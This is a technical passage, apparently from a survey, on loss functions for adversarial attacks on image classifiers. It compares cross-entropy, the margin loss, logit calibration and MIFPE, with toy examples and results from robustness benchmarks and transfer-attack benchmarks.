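The loss adds up a contribution from every logit gap, but the decision depends only on the smallest one. Many classes with logits moderately below that of y can therefore raise the loss as much as one class whose logit exceeds it. If the logit margin is m, the sum lies between exp(−m), when one other class has a logit far above the rest, and (K − 1) exp(−m), when all the other classes have equal logits. The loss therefore determines the logit margin only to within log(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes. On the decision boundary, where m = 0, the loss can be anything from log 2 to log K.

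*Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) plots the logit margin around an image instead of cross-entropy, because no contour of cross-entropy marks the decision boundary. For ten classes, with equal logits for all nine wrong classes, the paper calculates a cross-entropy of 2.30 at a tie and 1.46 when the true class's logit leads by 1. If only one wrong class were close and the other eight were far behind, the same lead would give a loss of about 0.31. The loss also changes little at larger leads, falling only from 0.15 to 0.01 as the lead grows from 4 to 8, which left large blank areas in the paper's cross-entropy plots.

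Even in the original three-class example, cross-entropy puts some points in the wrong order. The loss is 0.93 at (0.87, 0.49), where the classifier is still correct, but only 0.83 at (−0.80, 0.51), where it outputs class 3. Both points are within the budget. This does not hurt the attack, because the loss reaches about 2.0 deep inside class 3.

### When the highest loss is in the wrong place

Ranking points in the wrong order can affect the attack's final result, however far the search climbs. Robey and colleagues show this in an example with linear logits. The input has two coordinates, x1 and x2. The true class has logit −x2, and the two wrong classes have logits −x1 and x1. The attack starts at (0, −1), where the logits are 1, 0 and 0, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8.

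The two wrong classes are equally likely at the start. The shortest route to one boundary leads up and to the left, and the shortest route to the other leads up and to the right. The cross-entropy gradient weights these two directions equally, so their sideways parts cancel and the gradient points straight up. Each boundary is 0.71 away by its shortest route, but an attacker moving straight up has to travel a distance of 1 to reach the point where all three classes tie.

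Within the budget, cross-entropy is highest at the top of the circle, where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0. The loss there is 0.97, and the classifier is still correct. Moving 0.8 diagonally instead gives the true class a logit of 0.43 and one wrong class a logit of 0.57, so the attack succeeds, but the loss is only 0.92. For every budget between 0.71 and 1, the loss is likewise highest at a correctly classified point even though a successful attack exists. More steps or restarts would not help, because the loss has no other local maximum within the budget.

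That separates this failure from a more familiar one. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) point out that with linear logits, cross-entropy is a convex function of the input. Its maxima then lie at the edge of the permitted region. There may be several with different loss values, and the starting point determines which one gradient ascent reaches. Random restarts, like those of Mądry and colleagues, are a sensible remedy for this dependence on the starting point.

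Trained networks also produce points in the wrong order. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10 image, an example first published in *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255.

| Version | Loss | True class | Highest wrong class | Other eight classes together | Prediction |
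|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.196 | 30.3% | 20.2% | 49.5% | Correct |
| Second | 1.057 | 34.7% | 57.5% | 7.8% | Wrong |

Both losses fall in the undecided range. In the first version, the perturbation spreads the probability taken from the true class over the other nine, so none of them exceeds the true class. In the second, the true class keeps more probability, but the attack succeeds because nearly all the rest goes to one other class.

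Liu and colleagues call inputs like the first "high-loss non-adversarial examples" and attribute them to the objective of minimising p_y. To illustrate this, they added many random perturbations to each of six images, flattened the perturbations onto a plane, and mapped both p_y and its lead over the highest wrong-class probability. The lowest regions of the two maps coincided for three of the six images. This illustrates the problem more than it tests the explanation, because random perturbations rarely come near the places a gradient attack reaches, and six chosen images cannot show how common the problem is.

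Their controlled count is more informative. They adversarially trained six networks of different designs on CIFAR-10 and attacked each with PGD on cross-entropy. They also ran three reference attacks: FAB, Jitter, and Carlini-Wagner (CW), which compares the true class with the highest-scoring other class. For each reference attack, they took the inputs on which it succeeded and PGD failed, then subtracted the loss of the successful example from the loss of PGD's failed one. A positive difference means that PGD reached a higher loss than the successful attack but still didn't cause a misclassification.

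On ResNet-18, there were 190 such inputs with the CW attack as reference, and PGD's loss was higher by 0.105 on average. With FAB as reference, there were 213 inputs and the average difference was 0.201. With Jitter, there were 173 and the difference was 0.107. The figures were similar on two other networks, and Liu and colleagues report the same pattern for the remaining three. They put the overall incidence at 1.5% to 3%.

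These differences are group averages, so some of the 190 inputs may be ordinary search failures, where PGD ended with a lower loss than the CW attack. The count also misses inputs on which both attacks failed. A high loss at PGD's final point does not prove that the maximum was in the wrong place, as it was in the example of Robey and colleagues, because more steps might have crossed the boundary. But the averages do show that weak optimisation cannot explain all of PGD's misses, because PGD must have reached a higher cross-entropy loss than the CW attack on many of these inputs.

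An attack that misses 190 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images overstates robust accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and differences between competing attacks are often about that size.

### The case for cross-entropy

The feature that causes these failures is also cross-entropy's main advantage. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) argues that losses built on probabilities provide more directions of attack because the softmax denominator includes every logit. A loss that compares only two classes depends on the choice of rival, and the attack may be unable to reach the rival with the highest logit. In the three-class example, that rival is class 2, but the cross-entropy gradient gives class 3 enough weight for the attack to find it immediately.

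*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) gives another toy example with three classes and linear logits. PGD on the two-class loss moves toward the runner-up class and gets stuck at the edge of the budget, while PGD on cross-entropy reaches the third class. The published numbers cannot produce this result, because the budget is 0.4 and the nearest boundary is 0.50 away. The example works as described with a budget of 0.6.

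Their experiments on trained networks are better evidence. They attacked 25 robust models with 100 steps of PGD and no restarts, using cross-entropy, the CW loss or the DLR loss, which is the CW loss divided by a difference of logits. On its own, cross-entropy beat the CW loss on only 2 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models. But when they used cross-entropy for the first 50 steps and the CW loss for the last 50, the attack was stronger than with either loss alone on all 25 models. On CIFAR-10, this lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 percentage points more than the better single loss did.

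The benefit of switching losses halfway seems to come from what cross-entropy adds rather than from the switch itself. Antoniou and colleagues also alternated the CW and DLR losses, and that gained almost nothing. Cross-entropy plausibly leads the search to regions where several classes' scores are rising relative to the true class's, and the two-class loss then pushes one of those scores above it.

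Another argument is that cross-entropy gives strong gradients early in an attack (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020, *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*). This holds only for targeted attacks, where the attacker minimises −log p_c for a chosen class c and the gradient is Σ_{m≠c} p_m (∇z_m − ∇z_c). At the start, the original class has nearly all the probability, so its term has a weight close to 1 and a downhill step moves straight towards the boundary between the original class and the target. The gradient becomes small only after the attack has succeeded.

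In an untargeted attack, the gradient is instead weakest at the start and grows as the attack progresses. The weights add up to 1 − p_y, so if p_y starts at 0.99, they total 0.01.

Ozbulak and colleagues generated 1,000 targeted adversarial examples with each loss on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, scaling every step so that the absolute changes to all pixels added up to the same total. Cross-entropy took 55 iterations on average to change the prediction, compared with 80 for raising the target's logit alone and 95 for a loss comparing the target with its strongest rival. Cross-entropy also needed the least ℓ2 perturbation. Using only the sign of the cross-entropy gradient took 116 iterations, the most of the four methods. The scaling partly explains this last result, because it penalises a step that changes every pixel equally. Under an ℓ∞ limit, such a step uses no more of the budget than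 changing one pixel by the same amount.

How much the choice of loss matters depends on the model. Yu and colleagues plotted the landscape around images for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, along the sign directions given by untargeted cross-entropy, targeted cross-entropy and the CW loss. All three directions crossed the boundary almost immediately, in some cases within one step of the 0 to 255 pixel scale. When the boundary is that close on every side, an attacker loses very little by following an imperfect mixture of directions. In 2019, Gowal and colleagues tested a wider range of models and found cross-entropy and the CW loss about equally good on most of them, with the CW loss slightly ahead in some cases.

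Liu and colleagues ran PGD on cross-entropy and the CW attack for 500 iterations each on CIFAR-10 images, against an adversarially trained ResNet-34. Both attacks succeeded on the same 54.71% of the images, PGD alone on another 1.84%, and the CW attack alone on another 1.57%. Running both would therefore have broken 58.1% of the images, compared with 56.6% for PGD by itself. On the same network trained with each of three other defences, however, the CW attack beat PGD by 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

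## The margin loss

The margin loss drops the probabilities and compares two logits:

M = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y.

M is the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class (the top rival) minus the logit of the true class y, so it is the negative of the logit margin. Many papers call it the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, who tested seven objectives and built their attacks on a version of this one. M is also the logarithm of the ratio of the top rival's probability to p_y, because the softmax denominator cancels in that ratio.

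The classifier is wrong if M is positive, because some wrong class outscores y, and right if M is negative. At M = 0, the outcome depends on how the classifier breaks ties. With cross-entropy, by contrast, any value between log 2 and log K can occur whether the classifier is right or wrong. Of the two perturbed CIFAR-10 images from Liu and colleagues, the correctly classified one has the higher cross-entropy but the lower margin loss (−0.41, compared with 0.51 for the misclassified one).

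### What the sign guarantees

In the fixed-budget problem, ties aside, an adversarial example exists exactly when the maximum of M within the budget is positive. If the maximum is positive, a wrong class outscores y at the point where M reaches it, so that point is an adversarial example. Conversely, if the budget contains an adversarial example, M is positive there, so the maximum must be positive too.

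Robey and colleagues use this fact to argue that defenders should keep cross-entropy but attackers should maximise the margin loss. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Minimising this bound during training forces the error down. An attacker who maximises the bound isn't guaranteed to cause a mistake, because the error can stay at 0 while the bound rises.

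Their example with linear logits shows how the margin loss differs from cross-entropy, which is highest there at a correctly classified point. The margin loss is M = |x1| + x2, which is −1 at the start and only −0.2 at that point. M has a maximum of 0.13 within the budget, at the two points reached by moving 0.8 diagonally, and the classifier is wrong at both.

However, the guarantee applies only to the global maximum. For a deep network, gradient ascent may stop at a lower value. If that value is negative, an adversarial example may still exist, just as it may after a failed attack with cross-entropy.

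Other losses have the same guarantee as the margin loss. The difference between the top rival's probability and p_y always has the same sign as M, so the guarantee holds for it too, although its gradient almost disappears when the classifier is confident. The guarantee even holds for the function that is 1 when the input is misclassified and 0 otherwise, which has no usable gradient at all. The guarantee ensures that a loss's maximum is the right point to look for, but a gradient-based attack also needs a gradient that leads there.

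The attack of Robey and colleagues, which maximizes the logit gap of each wrong class separately, nearly matched AutoAttack, the ensemble of Croce and Hein, on nine robust CIFAR-10 models. It measured robust accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher, even though AutoAttack used more iterations and restarts. But AutoAttack's figure was lower on every model, so the margin-based attack missed some adversarial examples on each one.

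They also tested the argument by training one ResNet-18 on perturbations from ten steps of ordinary PGD and another on perturbations from ten steps of their own attack. At the best checkpoint of each run, robust accuracy under APGD was 44.4% with PGD and 44.3% with their attack. At the last checkpoint, it was 42.6% with PGD and 44.1% with their attack. The margin-based perturbations prevented most of the decline that often occurs late in adversarial training, but they did not raise the peak accuracy. Their attack also made training slower, because it runs once for every wrong class.

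### The gradient and the missing division

Where there is a single top rival r, the gradient is

∇M = ∇z_r − ∇z_y.

The gradient of the margin loss is one of the directions that cross-entropy mixes, the one for the top rival, r. It is perpendicular to the surface where the logit gap z_y − z_r equals its value at the current input. On the decision boundary between y and r, that surface is the boundary itself, so the gradient is normal to the boundary. Away from the boundary, the gradient points along the shortest ℓ2 route to it if the logits are linear, but only approximately if they are curved.

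The boundary with r may not be the nearest one, because the margin loss selects r by the logit gap alone, without dividing the gap by the norm of its gradient. PGD rescales the gradient at each step, but only after the loss has selected r, so the rescaling changes only how far the input moves. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) argues that the margin loss keeps an attack from drifting because it always identifies the "nearest competitor". That competitor is the class with the closest score, and its boundary may not be the closest to the input.

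In the three-class example, with logits z1 = 3, z2 = 2 + 0.5a and z3 = 1 + 4b, the margin loss at (0, 0) is −1 and the top rival is class 2. The gradient is (0.5, 0), so a step of length 1 ends at (1, 0), on the edge of the budget. There z2 is 2.5, still below 3. The gradient is still (0.5, 0), so the next step goes past the edge and projection returns the point to (1, 0). The attack is stuck at a local maximum with a loss of −0.5, although at (0, 1) the loss would be 2 and the classifier would output class 3.

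The loss rose from −1 to −0.5, but the distance to the nearest decision boundary is still 0.5. At (1, 0), the boundary with class 2 is 1 away and the boundary with class 3 is 0.5 away. The closest boundary point is now (1, 0.5), which lies outside the budget.

### Kinks and local maxima

The top rival changes where two wrong classes tie, which in the example is the line b = 0.25 + 0.125a. The loss is continuous across this line, but its gradient jumps from (0.5, 0) below it to (0, 4) above it. On the line the gradient is undefined, so software has to use the gradient for one of the tied classes or average the two.

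How an attack handles a tie between two wrong classes seldom matters, because it rarely lands exactly on one, but the example from Robey and colleagues starts at a tie. Picking either wrong class moves the attack diagonally to a misclassified point, while averaging the two gradients moves it straight up to the same correctly classified point that cross-entropy reaches. Adding a small random shift to the starting point avoids the problem.

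Away from the tie, a kink matters because it separates starting points that lead to one class from those that lead to another. For linear logits, no single gap has false maxima within the budget. They appear only when the loss takes the largest of several gaps, which is why some attacks make a separate run for each wrong class. In the three-class example, an attack that starts above the line b = 0.25 + 0.125a moves up and succeeds, while one that starts below it moves right and stays below. About 34% of the disc of possible starting points lies above the line, so a uniformly random start succeeds about a third of the time, and at least one of ten such starts succeeds 98.5% of the time.

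Gowal and colleagues give an even simpler example, with a single input and three classes. The attacker can reach one wrong class within the budget by moving left. On the right, the other wrong class scores higher than the first but never overtakes the true class, so an attack that starts there moves to the right-hand end and fails. Half of the starting points are on each side, so at least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. In a second version, the reachable class outscores the other wrong class only near the left-hand end, and the success rate with two starts falls to 25%.

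To measure how often this happens beyond a hand-picked example, they drew a million random three-class linear classifiers. When an adversarial example existed, PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. It never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. They expect these failures to matter more for good classifiers, which leave fewer wrong classes within reach. The size of the effect in random linear classifiers is a poor estimate of its size in trained networks, where the logits are curved and even a single gap can have several maxima.

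### Why two classes make no difference

With two classes there is only one rival, so the attack cannot pick the wrong one. Cross-entropy is then

CE = log(1 + exp(M)),

which increases whenever M increases. Its gradient is ∇CE = p_r ∇M, where p_r is the probability of the other class. The two gradients point the same way and differ only in length.

A normalised step or a sign step discards the gradient's length, so PGD follows the same path with either loss. So does APGD, because its step size depends on whether the loss increased, and the two losses always increase together. This equivalence assumes exact arithmetic. On a computer, p_r can round to zero, which makes the cross-entropy gradient zero, while the margin loss still gives a direction.

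The equivalence also fails for attacks that add the loss to the size of the perturbation. The length of the loss gradient then determines how the attack balances success against distance, so the two losses can behave differently even with two classes.

With three or more classes, the two gradients can point in different directions. They differ most when several rival classes have similar scores, or when a rival class with a low score has a steep gradient, as class 3 does in the three-class example.

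### Going past the boundary

The margin loss M continues past zero once the input is misclassified, and then measures how far the winning class leads the true one. This lead is irrelevant when counting errors on a model the attacker can inspect, but it is useful in a transfer attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on one model, the surrogate, and uses it against another, the victim, whose gradients the attacker cannot access.

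Carlini and Wagner control the lead with a confidence parameter κ. For a targeted attack on class t, they add a multiple of

f = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ )

to the size of the perturbation and minimise the sum. With κ = 0, f falls to zero as soon as class t draws level and stays there. After that, only the penalty on size is active, so the attack settles at the boundary. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until class t leads every other class by κ.

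This lead is measured in logits, and the extra distance needed to gain it depends on the class. In the three-class example, an attack on class 3 ends at (0, 0.5) with κ = 0 and at (0, 1) with κ = 2, which is 0.5 further. An attack on class 2 would have to go from a = 2 to a = 6 for the same lead, which is 4 further.

A lead helps with transfer because the two models have different boundaries, so an input just past the surrogate's boundary may still be on the correct side of the victim's. Suppose that, at the adversarial example, each logit differs by at most Δ between the two models. Then the target's logit is at most Δ lower on the victim than on the surrogate, and any competitor's is at most Δ higher, so a lead above 2Δ on the surrogate is enough to make the victim predict the target class.

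*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses a similar pair of quantities, measured in probabilities, in a proof about targeted transfer. One is the target's lead under an idealised classifier, and the other is the discrepancy between that classifier and a real one. The proof assumes a limit on the expected discrepancy, which an attacker does not know in practice.

Carlini and Wagner tested the idea on handwritten digits with two networks, each trained on half of the data. As κ increased from 0 to 20, the share of adversarial examples that transferred rose roughly linearly to nearly 100%. When they trained the victim with defensive distillation, a defence in which a network learns from another network's softened probabilities, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40.

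These attacks had no fixed budget, so a higher κ also allowed larger perturbations. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra size alone. Separating the effect of κ from the effect of size requires comparing attacks under the same budget.

### Targeted transfer and logit calibration

Making a victim model output one chosen class is much harder than making it output any wrong class. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2021 that part of the apparent difficulty came from stopping attacks after a few iterations. With enough iterations, they got much better results from the logit loss, −z_t. Minimising this loss raises the target class's logit, z_t, without regard to the other classes.

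In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) investigated why cross-entropy does worse. (This Weng is not the author of the CLEVER score.) They attacked a ResNet-50 on 50 images and tracked the highest logits. Under cross-entropy, the target logit's lead grew quickly in the first few iterations and then levelled off, and further iterations lowered all the leading logits together. Under the logit loss, the lead kept growing.

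Their explanation is that the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes. With two classes, a lead of 6 already gives the target a probability of 99.8%, leaving almost nothing to improve. To delay this, they divide the logits by some factor before applying softmax, which they call calibration. They tried three forms:

- Temperature: divide every logit by a constant T. The lead then has to be T times as large to produce the same probability.
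- Margin: divide every logit by the current gap between the two highest. Once the target is ahead, its probability can never exceed 73%, however large the lead.
- Angle: divide each logit by the length of the class's weight vector and the length of the network's final feature vector. The attacker then maximises the target's rescaled logit directly, without cross-entropy.

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and four networks, with each network in turn as the surrogate and the other three as victims. Every attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, ran for 300 iterations, and used the same momentum and random image transformations. The table gives the percentage of images that the victim assigned to the target class, averaged over five runs.

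| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | T = 5 | Margin | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 42.7 | 71.8 | 77.8 | 76.5 | 77.2 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 29.1 | 62.4 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 65.2 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 18.4 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.3 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

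Cross-entropy does much worse than the other losses, and the gap grows mostly in later iterations, as the explanation predicts. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, cross-entropy had a success rate of 27.0% after 20 iterations, and the logit loss had 31.4%. Over the next 280 iterations, cross-entropy gained 16 points and the logit loss gained 40. The calibrations improve on the logit loss by only a few points, and two of them do worse than the logit loss when VGG-16 is the surrogate.

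A vanishing gradient cannot be the whole explanation, because the attacks take sign steps, which discard the gradient's length. With two classes, dividing the logits by T would leave the gradient's direction unchanged, so any effect would have to come from rounding or from how momentum adds up successive gradients. With 1,000 classes, T also changes the direction, because it changes how cross-entropy weights the competitors. A low T puts nearly all the weight on the target's strongest competitor, so the direction approaches that of the margin loss, while a high T spreads the weight evenly.

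Weng and colleagues derive that, as T grows, the weights all approach one over the number of classes. The sum of the classes' weight vectors is close to zero, so the competitors' contributions roughly cancel, leaving the direction of the logit loss. Their measurements agree with this. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the attack's success rate at T = 100 was 72.3%, almost the same as with the logit loss. Success was 19.5% at T = 0.5, peaked at 77.8% at T = 5 and then declined slowly. The best direction for transfer on this pair therefore depends somewhat on the competitors, but much less than the direction of ordinary cross-entropy does.

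The choice of target changes the ranking of the methods. On the same pair of networks, when the target was the class with the second-highest initial score, cross-entropy succeeded on 77.4% of the images and margin calibration on 87.4%. When the target was the lowest-scoring of the 1,000 classes, cross-entropy fell to 7.0% and margin calibration to 23.0%, while the logit loss succeeded on 52.4% and angle calibration on 66.3%. In a small test of 100 images on Google's commercial image-recognition service, the logit loss reached the target on 16, T = 5 on 15 and margin calibration on 12.

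Three of the same researchers returned to the problem that each surrogate needs its own calibration. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, found that both the spread of the logits and the lead of the top class vary widely, the first between networks and the second between images. Dividing the logits by their standard deviation and a temperature beat the logit loss but not the earlier calibrations. The standard deviation grows along with the target's logit, and the division ends up flattening the probabilities too much. Their final version divides by

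(z_top − μ) / (σT),

where z_top is the highest logit and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the logits. They report that it outperforms the three earlier calibrations.

A more recent benchmark found no advantage for calibration over the plain logit loss. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) generated targeted examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on eight networks, including the surrogate, and five defences. The average success rate was 14.8% for the logit loss and 14.5% for logit calibration, which the benchmark lists as a single method. Success rates were far lower than in the 2023 experiments, although the budget and number of iterations were the same. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, for example, the logit loss succeeded on 22.8% of the images, compared with 62.4% in the 2023 experiments.

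Much of this drop probably comes from the setup. Even on the surrogate, both attacks reached the target on only about 57% of the images, so many attempts had failed before they were transferred to another network. The benchmark used momentum as its default base attack, while the 2023 experiments added random transformations for every loss. Wang and colleagues also recommend newer versions of the ResNet weights, which are more robust. The small advantage of calibration in 2023 may therefore depend on the networks and on the rest of the attack.

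The best method in this part of the benchmark, Clean Feature Mixup, averaged 37.7%. It randomly mixes the network's internal features for the adversarial image with those of ordinary images while the attack is running. The two other feature-based methods that Wang and colleagues name averaged 11.6% and 13.3%, below the logit loss, so their results do not support their conclusion that changing internal features consistently beats changing the output logits. An attacker can also use feature mixing and a different loss together. Weng, Luo and Li combined their calibration with a modified form of feature mixing and report that the combination did better than either alone.

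## Why the scale of the logits matters

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change the classifier's decisions or input margins, because the order of the logits and the ties between them stay the same. The rescaled classifier therefore has the same adversarial examples, but its cross-entropy is different, and the gradient of the cross-entropy points in a different direction.

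### One classifier at five scales

In the three-class example (z1 = 3, z2 = 2 + 0.5a, z3 = 1 + 4b), multiplying the logits by c puts class 3 behind class 2 by c at (0, 0), so softmax gives it exp(−c) times as much probability. The cross-entropy gradient there is proportional to

(0.5, 4 exp(−c)).

The table shows the end point of one normalised step of length 1, which uses the whole budget. The values of z3 are in the original units, so the attack succeeds if z3 is above 3.

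| Scale factor c | Loss at (0, 0) | End of the step | z3 there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | (0.14, 0.99) | 4.96 | Success |
| 1 | 0.41 | (0.32, 0.95) | 4.79 | Success |
| 2 | 0.14 | (0.68, 0.74) | 3.94 | Success |
| 3 | 0.05 | (0.93, 0.37) | 2.48 | Failure |
| 5 | 0.007 | (1.00, 0.05) | 1.22 | Failure |

The step succeeds if it takes b past 0.5, which requires exp(−2c) > 1/192, or c below about 2.63. At higher scales, nearly all the weight goes to class 2, which the attack cannot reach. At c = 3 the second step succeeds, because class 3 has almost caught up with class 2 after the first. At c = 5 the attack settles near (1, 0), where the margin loss also gets stuck.

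At the other extreme, as c approaches 0, the gradient gives every wrong class nearly the same weight, as a high temperature does in targeted attacks. Equal weighting works well in the three-class example, where the steep class dominates the sum, but poorly for a network with many classes that the attacker cannot reach.

A larger scale can also make a failing attack succeed. In Robey and colleagues' example, where two wrong classes pull in opposite directions, cross-entropy is highest at a correctly classified point. Doubling the logits makes the loss 0.85 at that point and 0.89 at the misclassified point that the attacker reaches by moving 0.8 diagonally. The highest losses within the budget are then at misclassified points.

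### The limit of a large scale

For logits multiplied by c, cross-entropy is

CE(cz) = log( 1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(c(z_i − z_y)) ).

The sum inside the logarithm has K terms, counting the 1. The largest is either 1 or exp(cM), where M is the margin loss, so the sum lies between this largest term and K times it. Taking logarithms and dividing by c gives

max(0, M) ≤ CE(cz)/c ≤ max(0, M) + (log K)/c.

As the scale c grows, (log K)/c goes to zero, and cross-entropy divided by c approaches the larger of zero and the margin loss. This limit equals the margin loss for a misclassified input and zero for a correctly classified one, so an attacker starting from a correctly classified input has no gradient to follow in the limit.

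When the logit scale c is large and there is a single top rival, the gradient points in nearly the same direction as the margin-loss gradient, as it does at a low temperature. But its length is roughly c exp(cM) times that of the margin-loss gradient. Since M is negative before the attack succeeds, the gradient becomes very small as c grows. This is a problem for PGD only because of floating-point rounding.

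### Underflow and rounding

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, trace the problem to Δ, the gap between the two highest logits. Their softmax formula subtracts the highest logit from all the others before taking exponentials, so the second-highest logit contributes exp(−Δ). If Δ is large enough, this number is too small to represent and becomes zero (underflow). Yu and Xu put the threshold for Δ at about 16.6 in half precision (16-bit), 103 in single precision (32-bit) and 744 in double precision (64-bit). These values follow from the smallest positive number each format can hold, which is 2^−149 for single precision.

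When the true class's logit exceeds the others by enough, the computed probabilities round to one for the true class and zero for every other class, and the computed gradient is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not move the input. The measured robust accuracy is then just the network's ordinary accuracy.

Rounding can distort the gradient well before that. The cross-entropy gradient contains the term (p_y − 1)∇z_y, which lowers the true class's logit. In single precision, 1 + exp(−Δ) rounds to exactly 1 once Δ passes about 17, so software that computes p_y − 1 by subtraction gets zero. The wrong classes' terms remain, because floating-point numbers can be very small without losing accuracy. At Δ = 20, the attack would therefore still raise the wrong classes' logits but no longer lower the true class's logit.

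Networks with no special defence have this problem too. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, examined a small CIFAR-10 network and found that many of the images on which attacks failed had a loss below 10^−8, which corresponds to a lead of more than 18. They point out that large weights inflate the logits, and training without a penalty on such weights does nothing to prevent this.

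One remedy they tried was to divide the logits by a constant. The other, which generally worked better, was to replace the true class in the loss with the runner-up, as a targeted attack would. They applied it to the images on which the ordinary attack had failed, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On a CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation (a layer that standardises the network's internal values), robust accuracy fell from 28.7% to 9.9% under the fast gradient sign method and from 6.3% to 0.1% under PGD. On the small network, the remedy lowered accuracy under the fast gradient sign method by 8.7 percentage points when the network had been trained without a penalty on large weights, but by only 4.5 points when it had been trained with one.

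### MIFPE

Yu and Xu propose choosing the scale separately for each input and each step. Their loss, MIFPE (for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), is cross-entropy on rescaled logits:

MIFPE = CE(Tz/Δ, y), with T around 1.

After the division, the highest logit leads the second by T. The software treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the division changes the weights of the classes without adding a term to the gradient. With T = 1, the division is the same as in the margin calibration that Weng, Luo and colleagues used for targeted transfer. In the three-class example, the lead at (0, 0) is already 1, so MIFPE takes the successful step to (0.32, 0.95), and it takes the same step whatever the scale of the original logits.

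The choice of T = 1 came from experiments on a two-class problem in half precision, where Yu and Xu found that the relative error of the gradient was smallest near that value. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive the best value instead. (This Yu is not the first author of *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*.) They assume the rounding error has a fixed maximum size, so the relative error is smallest where the gradient is longest. For two classes and a correctly classified input, the gradient's length is proportional to T/(1 + exp(T)), which peaks at T = 1.28. With more classes, the best value depends on all the logits, so they recompute it at every step.

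On 15 CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget, the refinement lowered measured robust accuracy by only 0 to 0.19 percentage points compared with T = 1. The assumption of a fixed error is also just partly right. It holds for p_y − 1, whose error comes from the spacing of floating-point numbers near 1, but not for the small probabilities, which are stored with nearly constant relative accuracy.

### Is rounding really the cause?

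If floating-point error weakens cross-entropy attacks, more precise arithmetic should strengthen them. Yu and Xu tested this on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. They held the rescaled lead at a chosen value T throughout the attack and ran 100 steps of PGD in half, single and double precision. Robust accuracy varied similarly with T in all three formats, except that the attack collapsed at a different value of T in each, as expected if underflow causes the collapse. Ordinary PGD, without rescaling, gave almost the same result in every format. Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision is not a practical solution, since it only delays underflow and slows the attack.

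The test also counts against part of Yu and colleagues' explanation. Their error bound is 2^−10 for half precision and 2^−52 for double, which is about four trillion times smaller. If rounding caused the variation with T below the point of collapse, double precision should have removed it.

The direction of the gradient is a more likely cause. Under MIFPE, the weight of another wrong class i relative to the runner-up r is exp(−T(z_r − z_i)/Δ). Far from the boundary, Δ is large and many classes contribute to the gradient, as in cross-entropy. As the attack nears the boundary, Δ shrinks and nearly all the weight moves to the runner-up, as in the margin loss. This shift does not depend on precision. Antoniou and colleagues made a similar change by switching losses halfway through the attack.

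The same mechanism would also explain another of Yu and Xu's observations. On images where PGD failed with cross-entropy but succeeded with MIFPE, the true class's lead under cross-entropy fell almost to zero in the first few iterations and then stayed positive, while under MIFPE it passed smoothly through zero. They attribute this to rounding error that grows as the lead shrinks. But the same pattern would appear if the attack kept mixing directions when it needed only one more push towards a single class.

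They also argue that the margin loss and similar losses make attacks weaker because they leave out most of the logits. In their experiment, the attack became stronger as more logits contributed to the gradient. But they controlled the number of contributing logits by scaling the logits until some probabilities underflowed, so the scale changed whenever the number did.

The largest improvements without underflow fit the explanation based on direction. On the TRADES network, where no lead exceeded about 10, robust accuracy was 55.21% with cross-entropy and 53.22% with MIFPE. On a network trained with another defence, hypersphere embedding, all the leads were below 1, far too small to cause underflow. MIFPE, which in this case enlarges the logits instead of shrinking them, still lowered robust accuracy from 61.43% to 53.85%.

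### Logits that are too small

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) found the same weakness in two of the 19 defended CIFAR-10 networks they studied in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*. Both had logits close to zero, and even their most confident predictions had a probability below 0.51, compared with almost 1 for the other networks.

Schwinn and colleagues rescaled the logits by dividing them by the largest absolute logit and multiplying by a tunable constant. On one of the two networks, the one by Jin and Rinard, this change alone lowered robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy from 52.34% to 18.29%. They suggest that small logits weaken an attack because the loss hardly changes between iterations. But small changes in the loss should not weaken APGD, because it takes sign steps and checks only whether the loss has increased. A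 more plausible problem is that small logits give all nine wrong classes nearly equal weight in the gradient.

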